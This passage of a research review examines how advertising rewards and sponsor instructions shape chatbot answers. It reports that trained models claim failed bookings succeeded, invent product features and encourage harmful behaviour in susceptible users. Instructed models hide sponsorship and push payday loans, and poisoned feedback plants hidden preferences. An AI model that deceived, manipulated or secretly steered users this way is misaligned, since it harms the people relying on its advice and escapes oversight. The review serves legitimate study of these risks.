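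Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each test pitch misrepresented the product. The table also shows how often simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's. A rate of 50 percent is a tie.

| Model and method | Customers prefer trained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57% |
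| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 40% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 6% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14% |

In a pitch for a watch case, the untrained model did not mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the model praised its "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft and flexible silicone, which was not in the product description. This kind of change is to be expected from the mattress example, because a specific material sounds more attractive than none and the simulated customers had no way to check it.

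The relative increases sound much larger than the absolute ones. A 57 percent rise for Qwen means about 15 misleading pitches among 1,024 products instead of 9, a difference that chance could easily produce. For Llama with text feedback, the number rose from about 23 to 27. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two runs it flagged 2.54 percent of them both before and after training. The whole increase comes from the other run, in which it flagged unusually few of the untrained model's pitches.

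The study's summary says that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning put Llama 6.3 percentage points above a tie in sales and raised misrepresentation by 6 percent. The 14 percent rise came from text feedback. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation but sold almost no better than before.

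El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The evidence here is somewhat stronger. With text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, or about 25 pitches to 37, and all three runs of the judge gave a higher rate after training than any run had before it. Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons across the two kinds of customer. But a model can evidently learn to sell better without becoming much less honest. After text feedback with these customers, Qwen's pitches won 58 percent of choices, while its misrepresentation rate barely moved, from 1.17 to about 1.2 percent.

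Results outside sales were mixed as well. When the models wrote social media posts about news articles, Qwen's rate of adding figures that were not in the article rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent with text feedback, while Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

What the judge measured is also somewhat unclear. As the judge, GPT-4o had to decide whether a pitch recommends, justifies or plays down unfair or deceptive business conduct, which is not quite the same as whether its claims match the product description. But human annotators agreed with the judge on 18 of the 20 pitches they checked.

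To test whether the sales gains would carry over to people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, close to the result with simulated customers. This supports using simulated customers to measure persuasion, but it doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded the participants. No participant bought a product or found out that a claim was wrong. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the effect.

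The experiment is weak evidence that training on sales makes a model less honest, and the effect in its sales task is small. The training pressure was also light, since the models chose between only two pitches per product and trained on them once. A platform that trained for many rounds on millions of purchases would apply far more pressure, and the experiment doesn't show whether dishonesty would keep growing.

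### What models learn from approval

Training a model on users' approval resembles training it on a commercial reward, because the model is rewarded for a user's reaction whether or not the answer helped. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking system returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded.

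In another setting, users asked a chatbot for advice about problems such as drug use, and some gave better ratings when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to distinguish them from the others and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It relied on clues in the prompt about the users' character, and this happened even when the prompt did not call them gullible.

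This selective behaviour is probably the most important finding for advertising. Suppose most borrowers compare loans carefully, but a few who urgently need money will accept the first one they see. A model rewarded for loan sales could learn to give balanced advice to the careful majority and push the sponsor's loan on the others, and its answers would look fine on average. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change in their manipulative models.

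The researchers deliberately created conditions that favoured manipulation. They used a small language model to simulate users and instructed it to reward bad behaviour. They argue that a few real users probably give feedback like this, which seems plausible, but their experiment does not show how many.

Meta has since published a test with real users, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot partly on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. The new reward had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

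| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row shows over-optimization in a product with real users. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The trained model learned this pattern and began ending conversations for no reason, in one case repeatedly saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

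Han and colleagues report that the Love reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so this part of the reward did little to encourage accuracy. They do not report that the chatbot became less truthful. The chatbot's goodbyes also show that a model can exploit a real-world reward in ways its developers did not intend. The goodbyes were easy to notice because they were absurd, but a slightly exaggerated product claim would be much harder to spot.

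*RLHS* (2025) trained models to advise simulated customers in a marketplace, which makes it the closest experiment to a shopping chatbot. With ordinary RLHF, in which customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose while the real benefit they got from it fell. The models learned to claim that products met customers' requirements when they did not, for example that a screen had 8K resolution. Customers' ratings were enough to reward these false claims without any advertiser involved, because customers rated the advice before they could find out what they had bought.

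### Telling a model to promote a sponsor

A platform can also simply instruct a model to favour sponsors. This is easier to study than training, and researchers have tested it on many more models. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend flights for a booking company. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain airlines. Each user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

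Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. Telling the models to put the customer first made them recommend it less often in many cases. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often when told this, in many cases more than 90 percent of the time.

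In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight, and the model could bring up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any answer, but the models favoured the sponsor in other ways. When they brought up the sponsored flight, they did not mention the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average, and they left out the price 21 percent of the time, mostly because of weaker models. Some also described the sponsored flight much more warmly. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95 percent of cases, although the researchers had assigned the sponsors at random.

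The most worrying results involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The researchers told ten models to promote a payday lender when this was necessary for the user's benefit, then had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Nine of the models recommended the lender at least 60 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it at most 1 percent of the time, so the instruction alone does not force a model to recommend a harmful product.

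*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user for a table defeated ordinary sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Harmful sponsored products are an exception, according to the paper, because user education and comparison websites probably would not help there.

These experiments show how models behave when a company's instructions conflict with a user's interests. They do not show that a commercial reward makes a model less honest, because nobody trained the models on clicks or sales. Wu and colleagues list training with a reward model as a method they did not test. The difference matters in practice because a user's request can apparently weaken the effect of an instruction, but we don't know whether asking for a table would weaken a preference learned in training.

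Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a model produces. In models that already omit prices and sponsorships when they promote something, a reward for sales would have many omissions to reinforce. A model trained on sales might therefore leave out more relevant facts before it began to state falsehoods.

### Can truthfulness be added to the reward?

A platform could reward honesty as well as sales, but penalizing false statements can still leave many misleading answers. In the mattress example, if a fact-checker reliably detects the false claim and subtracts 6 points from the reward for any answer that makes it, the share of such answers falls from 21 percent to less than 0.1 percent. But the share of vague answers, which mislead users without saying anything false, rises from 31 to 40 percent. Accurate answers recover only to 60 percent, compared with 90 percent before any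 training.

Williams and colleagues had a similar result when they tried to repair their booking assistant by using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other settings the filter often reduced harmful behaviour, though no version of it worked best everywhere. Adding ordinary safety training data was not very effective against the harmful advice, even when it made up to 75 percent of the total.

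El and Zou's models made misleading claims despite an instruction to stay true to the description, which shows that an instruction is not a sufficient safeguard. But the instruction was only in the prompt, and training never penalized false claims, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well such a penalty would work. El and Zou suggest testing one, and they warn that no single check can catch every kind of misbehaviour.

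There is better evidence for delaying the reward. *RLHS* simulated what would happen after a purchase and let customers give their ratings with this knowledge. The chatbot then learned to admit when a product lacked a feature, and customers got more real benefit from its advice. It also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although its training had covered only the marketplace. *RLHS* relied on simulated customers and outcomes, but a shop could easily copy the idea by counting a sale only after the return period has ended.

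Han and colleagues' experiment suggests that the weight of the commercial reward also matters. At a weight of 0.1, the Love reward reduced helpfulness only slightly and did not produce the repeated goodbyes. For future work, the researchers suggest a stricter method that gives the model the Love reward only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. A platform could apply the same rule to sales, and like the hard rules in the second section, it would hold no matter how much revenue was at stake. The accuracy score would also have to account for what an answer leaves out.

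Both remedies depend on someone finding out that the advice was bad. A customer will notice that a screen does not have 8K resolution, but the borrower from the second section never learns of the cheaper loan, so a delayed reward would still count that sale as a success.

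## Whether users notice paid steering and whether labels help

Users who realize that a chatbot is promoting a product can discount its praise or look for advice elsewhere. Several experiments have measured how often people realize this, and two of them also tested a "Sponsored" label. In all of these experiments, researchers instructed a chatbot to promote something rather than training it on an advertiser reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about paid steering through training.

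### Choosing an ebook

Salvi and colleagues ran the largest experiment on products in two preregistered parts in January and February 2026. The 2,012 participants were US adults who regularly read ebooks. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles and expected to receive it. Whenever the system retrieved books for a participant, it picked a fifth at random to be sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and without any promotion people should have chosen a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

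Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top and no label. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The chatbot came in four versions:

- **Chat placement:** it showed the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally.
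- **Chat persuasion:** it had instructions to push users strongly towards sponsored books and never to reveal this.
- **Labelled persuasion:** it pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and each of those books had a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** it had instructions to be subtle enough that users would not notice, and to describe all books at similar length.

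| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

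The models rarely lied about the books. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, tied it to the reader's stated tastes, and added caveats to their descriptions of competing books. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, and the link was stronger than for any form of praise. This is only a correlation, because the experiment didn't control when the models used each technique. If the caveats did sway readers, that would help explain why so few people noticed the steering, because a lukewarm description of a competing book looks like honest criticism, whereas gushing praise may make a reader suspicious.

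### What the detection figures measure

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes marked the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy was the share of marked books that were sponsored, and participants who said no scored zero.

The 17.9 percent figure for chat persuasion is low mainly because most participants did not notice the promotion. Only 22 percent reported any bias, but 80 percent of the books those participants marked had been promoted.

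The 22 percent figure may overstate how many participants noticed the steering. About 11 percent also reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally, and only 38 percent of the books they marked were sponsored. Some people apparently report bias whatever the chatbot does, or object to something other than the steering. Every version of the experiment included sponsored placement, so it can't show how many people would suspect a chatbot that promoted nothing.

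The 35.1 percent for labelled persuasion is harder to interpret because the question was about bias. Someone who saw the label but considered the recommendation fair would have answered no and scored zero, so the other two thirds of participants did not necessarily overlook the labels. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that participants may have noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice.

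### What concealment costs the advertiser

Instructing the models to be subtle made the promotion harder to notice but also less effective. Compared with chat placement, which used the same interface without any persuasion, chat persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points and detection accuracy by 14. Concealed persuasion raised them by 14 and 6 points, respectively. Both effects were about 40 percent as large with concealment, which suggests that the models mostly pushed less hard rather than hiding the same push better.

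An advertiser might still prefer the concealed version. It led about 14 more people in every hundred to choose a sponsored book, while the share who reported bias did not differ significantly from the share under neutral descriptions. If users leave a chatbot when they notice it promoting products, a platform could earn more in the long run from weaker steering that few people notice.

However, this trade-off comes from a single set of instructions. The instructions required descriptions of similar length, which removed one of the models' main techniques, and most of the drop in persuasion accompanied changes like this in how the models described the books. Different instructions or training might produce a different balance.

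### A dollar or the book

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the book they had chosen by letting them keep it or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction, because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the dollar more often.

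That claim seems too strong. More than 60 percent of participants in every condition preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so most of them cannot have cared much about their choice. The test also compared the chosen book with a dollar, not with the book the participant would have chosen without the promotion, so someone could have kept a sponsored book even if they would have liked another one more.

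The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points after search placement, which could be chance, by 3.2 points after chat placement, and by about 5 points after each kind of persuasion. In the chat persuasion group, most people stood by their choice after learning how the chatbot had promoted the book, but 26 of the 152 who had kept it (about one in six) now took the dollar, and 5 people switched the other way.

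The drop after the explanation was just as large among participants who had read the warning and seen the labels. Its description of the experiment as a study of manipulation may have made some people want to reject the book on principle, but these participants still seem to have learned something from the explanation that the labels had not conveyed.

### Noticing does not always protect

In an earlier experiment, far more people noticed the steering. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, asked 528 people in the UK to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. Participants first spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4 chatbot about the books. The chatbot had instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood* with half of them and *Kafka on the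 Shore* with the other half, but not to lie. When one participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels, the chatbot conceded that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy, then recommended the realistic *Norwegian Wood* as a chance to try something new.

Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choice of about 36 percent of participants. The experiment did not include a neutral chatbot, but if steering worked equally well in both directions, the shift from neutral would be about half as large. The choice was also hypothetical, since nobody bought or received a book.

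About 61 percent of participants said that the chatbot had tried to influence them, compared with 22 percent under chat persuasion in the later study. Noticing was easier in the earlier study because the instructions explained that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, there were only two books to watch, and a correct answer earned a £2 bonus. The chatbot steered everyone, so a lucky guess also counted as noticing. But 96 percent of those who noticed also named the right book, which means few of them can have been guessing.

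People who noticed the steering were still more likely to choose the favoured novel. The effect looked somewhat smaller for them than for those who didn't notice, but the evidence for that difference is weak. The steering may still have worked on them because the chatbot was their main source of information about the novels. They could discount its enthusiasm but could not supply the facts it left out. Salvi and colleagues likewise asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. Both experiments therefore support the premise that users cannot fully correct for paid influence, but only for users who don't check another source.

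### Ads in everyday answers

Most chatbot conversations are not about shopping, and ads may be even harder to recognize in them. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals, writing a story or drafting a cover letter. They told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabelled ads in the text of the answers, and the third saw the same kind of ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer containing an ad. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

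About half of the third group did not notice the link, although the researchers had modelled it on Google's search ads and the average conversation mentioned advertised products almost eight times. In *Ads That Talk Back*, a later presentation of the study, Tang, Sun and colleagues report that only two people clicked on it. Between 67 and 88 percent of participants in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many of them didn't think of these as advertising. One assumed that the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for sources, which made the answers seem more credible.

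With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more helpful and credible than the one without ads. Labelling the ads lowered the ratings. The six groups had only about 30 people each, so these differences are uncertain, and the study did not measure whether anyone bought anything. The results still suggest that a platform can't rely on complaints to learn whether its ads mislead people. Ads can also end up in text that users ask the chatbot to write. One participant, apparently a teacher, asked for a cover letter and received one in which the applicant praised the design website Canva.

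Around 18 participants asked the chatbot about the ads, often to have them removed, while fewer clicked on the label. One participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. The participant later complained that the chatbot had lied.

In an experiment described on the website ProMarket, Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. They did not detect the steering, and they spent over a euro more on average than people who used ordinary search, for items with no better customer ratings. The instructions do not explain the whole increase, because people who used the normal ChatGPT or Google's Gemini also spent more than the search group. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the models' tendency to favour established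 brands. Chatbot users spent more than the search group even though they reported less trust.

All of these studies recruited and paid their participants. None used data from a commercial chatbot's own customers, so we don't know how often people recognize or act on paid recommendations in normal use.

### Comparison with ads elsewhere

People also miss advertising in search results. Salvi and colleagues write that many users struggle to identify ads correctly, citing a 2018 study of ad disclosure in search engines by Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues. The search page in Salvi and colleagues' own study allows a more direct comparison, although its paid placements had no labels. Only 12 percent of participants who used it reported any bias, and the books they marked were hardly more likely to be sponsored than books picked at random.

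People noticed the persuasive chatbot's steering more often than they noticed paid placement on a search page. The chatbot is still the greater concern because it had a much larger effect on what people chose. With the persuasive chatbot, people chose sponsored books 41 percentage points more often than chance, compared with about 2 points on the search page, which is within the margin of error. People have long had trouble recognizing native advertising, but this matters more when the advertising is so effective.

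### What a label has to say

In the ebook experiment, participants chose sponsored books 55.5 percent of the time with the "Sponsored" labels and the warning, compared with 61.2 percent without them. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the result doesn't rule out a useful effect. A 15-point drop would remove almost half of the increase from persuasion over neutral placement. The labelled group also took part about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

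There is good reason to expect a weak effect, though, because the label identified only the sponsored book, while much of the persuasion was in the unlabelled descriptions of the other books. The models described those books about as unfavourably as they did without labels, and occasionally even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The warning said that the chatbot would promote some books, but readers could easily take this to mean extra praise for the labelled book, not unfair criticism of its competitors.

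A political experiment shows that more informative disclosure can work. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The first group saw no disclosure. The second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. The third saw the same label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including its position, its method and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot was identical for all three groups.

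Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. With the chatbot's instructions on view, it rose by only 6.3 points. Almost everyone who saw the AI label remembered it, so the label did not fail because people overlooked it. It failed, most likely, because it told them nothing new, since 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group knew that they were talking to an AI. (Nearly 30 percent of the group without any label also remembered seeing one, which is a reason to be careful with studies that simply ask people whether they noticed a label.)

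Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the card made the difference, and they expect people might pay less attention to it after seeing it many times. The result also may not apply to purchases, because people may resist a campaign trying to change their political opinions more than a shop trying to sell them a novel. But it fits the ebook experiment, where a full explanation changed some people's minds after a label had not. A disclosure seems to help most when it says what the chatbot is trying to get the user to do, and how.

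Participants who read the disclosure card thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so platforms have a commercial reason to avoid such disclosures. A faint "Sponsored" link may satisfy a labelling rule while reducing the advertiser's sales only slightly.

### From instructed models to trained ones

Most people don't notice when a fluent and mostly truthful answer favours one product. This is the main finding that carries over to paid steering through training, since there is no obvious reason why people would notice more often if the preference came from training. The size of the effect is much less certain to carry over. Salvi and colleagues instructed their models to push as hard as they could and told the models that participants had agreed to be deceived. A platform that cared about its reputation might steer far more gently, and a KL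 penalty could limit how much training changes the model.

Training could also make steering harder to notice than any of these instructions did. A platform might reward sales and penalize answers that users rate badly. If users gave bad ratings when they felt that someone was selling to them, the highest rewards would go to answers that sell without seeming like promotion. No experiment has tested whether a model would learn to sell this way.

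The book experiments also made detection easier than it would often be in practice. Participants saw the favoured book next to its competitors and could compare the descriptions. A borrower can't make that comparison if the chatbot's answer leaves out the cheaper loan. But people may check a loan more carefully than a free ebook, or ask a friend about it. The stakes in these experiments were at most a few euros. Each participant also used the chatbot only once, so the experiments can't show whether people would become more suspicious or more trusting over months of use.

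Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, suggest that users look for words such as "sponsored", be wary of products that are not widely known, and watch for sudden changes of tone. This should help users spot clumsy insertions, but it would not help much against a trained preference for a famous lender, which may come with no label and no change of tone. Users who distrust every unfamiliar brand will also reject good products from new companies.

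A useful label for a trained preference would be harder to write than the card in the political experiment, which could quote the chatbot's instructions. A model that learned its preference in training may have no such instructions, so the platform would have to describe the effect of the payment instead. In the loan example from the second section, it could say: "This lender pays us. Without payment we would recommend its loan in 50 percent of answers like this one, and we now recommend it in 90 percent." The platform would need a baseline without payment to calculate these figures. Nobody has tested how borrowers would react to such a statement.

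## How influence acquired in training can stay hidden and how it could be found

To fill in a label like that, a platform would have to count answers. The figures of 50 percent without payment and 90 percent with it are rates across many answers from two models, so a borrower who reads one answer doesn't see either figure.

A preference stored in the model's parameters can't be traced to any sponsored text, and no specific sentence in an answer can be labeled as sponsored. The preference lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model, even if the sponsor's contract ended months earlier.

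### Why one answer is not enough

According to the formula in the second section, training on an advertiser reward only changes how likely the model is to give answers that the reference model could already give. In the loan example, the trained model may recommend the sponsor's loan in the same words as the reference model, but more often, so no sentence in the answer exists solely because of the payment.

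Suppose an expert reads one answer and has to guess which of the two equally likely models wrote it. If both models use the same wording, reading more carefully does not help, and the best strategy is to guess the trained model whenever the answer recommends the sponsor's loan. If the trained model recommends that loan 90 percent of the time, the expert is right 70 percent of the time. If it does so 55 percent of the time, the expert is right 52.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

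### How many answers a test needs

A tester who collects many answers from both models can do much better. A common standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time and finds a real difference 80 percent of the time. The number of answers it needs from each model is roughly

15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two recommendation rates and d is the difference between them.

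| Rate without payment | Rate with payment | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | about 20 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,570 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,320 |

A hundred answers are far too few to tell a recommendation rate of 50 percent from one of 55 percent. A model with a true rate of 50 percent will, by chance, recommend the loan at least 55 times in 100 about 18 percent of the time. The last row is the predatory loan from the second section. Doubling the rate of this rare recommendation hardly changed the KL penalty, and the increase is also hard to find by counting.

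These numbers assume that the tester knows which lender to check and which users are affected. If a platform has 1,000 possible sponsors and a tester checks each one at the 5 percent standard, about 50 innocent companies will look suspicious. To detect a rise from 50 to 55 percent while making even one false alarm unlikely, the tester needs about 4,800 answers from each model. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose the model always recommends the sponsor's loan to the tenth of borrowers who need money urgently and treats everyone else as before. The overall rate rises only from 50 to 55 percent, but a tester who examined those borrowers separately would need only about a dozen answers from each model to detect the change.

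The wording of the question matters too, because asking the same question 1,570 times measures only the model's response to that question. Wu and Bao point out that answers vary with the prompt and with the settings used to generate them, so a regulator may find it difficult to reproduce a violation, or even to confirm one.

The main obstacle is finding a valid comparison, since a few thousand answers cost little to collect. Suppose a tester without the reference model collects 100,000 answers and finds that the chatbot recommends the lender 55 percent of the time, give or take 0.3 points. Payment may have raised that rate from 50 percent, or the rate may have been 55 percent without it. Collecting more answers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help the tester tell which is true. Comparing it with other lenders' rates wouldn't help either, since models recommend some companies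 more often for reasons unrelated to payment.

### Where a hidden preference can come from

If the platform sold the preference deliberately, some of its staff know about it, and there should be a contract, an advertiser reward and a record of the training that used that reward. An inspector with the power to demand documents might find these without any statistical analysis.

A model can also learn to favour a sponsor by accident. As the first section described, this may happen if developers train it on users' ratings of sponsored answers, and the preference may persist afterwards. Wu and Bao write that developers still lack a way to use such answers in feedback training without biasing the model, and that they need practical ways to remove sponsored content a model has already learned.

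Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed that ordinary ratings can strengthen such a bias even if the raters don't share it. They trained a small open model so that, on certain prompts, it tended to write either a good answer containing the word "AI" or a poor answer without it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. In 41 percent of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.12 percent, only the rejected answer did. With human raters, the figures were 36 and 1.3 percent.

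GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself. When two answers had similar content, it chose the one without the word 79 percent of the time. But each pair records only which answer won, not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word as well as quality. On new pairs with similar content, the reward model scored the answer with the word higher 77 percent of the time, and the average gap was 0.61 points.

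Under the RLHF formula, a gap of 0.61 points multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 450 if β is 0.1, an illustrative value. This would raise the word's share of answers from 19 to 99 percent. In the experiment, the share rose from 19 to 100 percent with both reinforcement learning and DPO.

Hahm and colleagues also tested promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. In these tests, they had the reward model pick the best of several answers instead of training the language model on its reward. All three brands appeared more often in the answers it picked.

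This is good evidence that the mechanism works but weak evidence that it occurs in practice, because the researchers built in the link between the bias and better writing. When they removed the quality difference, the bias did not grow. When answers with the word were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 answers still raised the share of answers containing the word from 11 to 33 percent. According to the paper, it is not yet known whether normal training produces such links. One seems plausible for sponsored answers, because advertisers may supply polished text. In the study by Tang and colleagues, people also rated GPT-4o as more helpful when its answers contained unlabelled ads.

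Replacing the model might not remove this kind of bias if the company keeps the feedback data. Hahm and colleagues trained two other models, which lacked the built-in link, with reward models fitted to the same pairs. The word's share rose from 10 to 21 percent in one and from 11 to 15 percent in the other. In another test, they mixed affected pairs into ordinary feedback data and found that 5 percent was enough to produce a bias comparable to the original.

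Known repairs worked only partly. Collecting new ratings and refitting the reward model slowed the growth of the bias by the fifth round, but the answers also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant patterns limited the word to 59 and 67 percent of answers, and their answers beat the original model's 64 and 70 percent of the time. Answers from a third design won over 90 percent of the time, but all of them contained the word.

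### When outsiders use the feedback channel

Outsiders could also plant a preference without the platform's knowledge. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a company that trains its model on users' upvotes and downvotes. In the simulation, one user with no special access could change the trained model for everyone, using only prompts and votes.

In the main tests, malicious feedback made up a tenth of the training data for a small open model. The share of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5 percent to as much as 65 percent. In a separate test, the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60 percent of open-ended programming answers. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in either case, so a company that checked only such scores before releasing the model would not have noticed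 either problem.

The effect on facts was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It mostly reverted to what it had learned earlier, and even when half of 10,000 training examples were malicious, the false claim appeared in only 16 percent of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer one familiar behaviour over another is easier than teaching it something new. Training a preference for a well-known brand would be the easier kind of change, though they did not test this. They also could not evaluate the safeguards that commercial systems may have.

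Honest users' votes offered limited protection because the effect depended mainly on the number of malicious votes rather than their share of the total. A company therefore can't rely on having many users and would have to look for suspicious patterns in the votes.

A chatbot might recommend the same loan whether the platform sold the recommendation, the model learned it from old ads, or a lender planted it with fake feedback. Who is responsible depends on which of these happened, and finding that out requires the company's training records, not just the chatbot's answers.

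### What different kinds of access can reveal

The methods for finding a trained preference differ in the access they need and in what they can detect.

| Method | What the tester needs | Brand names | Framing and omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad classifier | The text of an answer | Yes, if the text reads like an ad | Rarely |
| Paired questions | Many answers from the chatbot | Yes, but not whether payment is the cause | Yes, with the same limit |
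| Comparison with the reference model | Answers from both models | Yes | Yes, if the tester measures them |
| Test of the reward model | The reward model and matched answers | Yes | Yes, if the matched answers differ in these ways |
| Audit for hidden objectives | Ideally the parameters and training data | Possibly | Possibly |

### Classifiers that look for ads

An ad classifier is a program that decides whether an answer contains an ad. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) collected answers from the search engines YouChat and Microsoft Copilot and had GPT-4 insert ads into some of them. Two small language models trained on these examples reached a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of at least 0.98 and a recall (the share of ads found) of at least 0.91 on a mix of topics.

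The detectors' mistakes are relevant to trained preferences. The ads they missed were almost all closely related to the question, as a sponsor's loan would be when someone asks about loans. GPT-4, which wasn't trained specifically for the task, had a precision of only 0.48. But when three people reread 50 of its false alarms, a majority agreed with GPT-4 in 26 cases. Some answers sounded like advertising even before anyone inserted an ad, so promotional language is an unreliable sign of payment.

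Classifiers also do worse on ads unlike the ones they trained on. In *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) built a simple classifier that was right about 98 percent of the time on the data from Schmidt and colleagues, but found only about a third of the ads that their own system wrote. A classifier with more varied training found about 90 percent, but only roughly half once they used its scores to make the ads harder to detect.

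Their work was part of Touché, a yearly research competition. In the official 2025 results, which Kim and colleagues reproduce, the best classifier missed 24 percent of the ads, and 21 percent of its alarms were false. The next two raised few false alarms but missed more than half of the ads.

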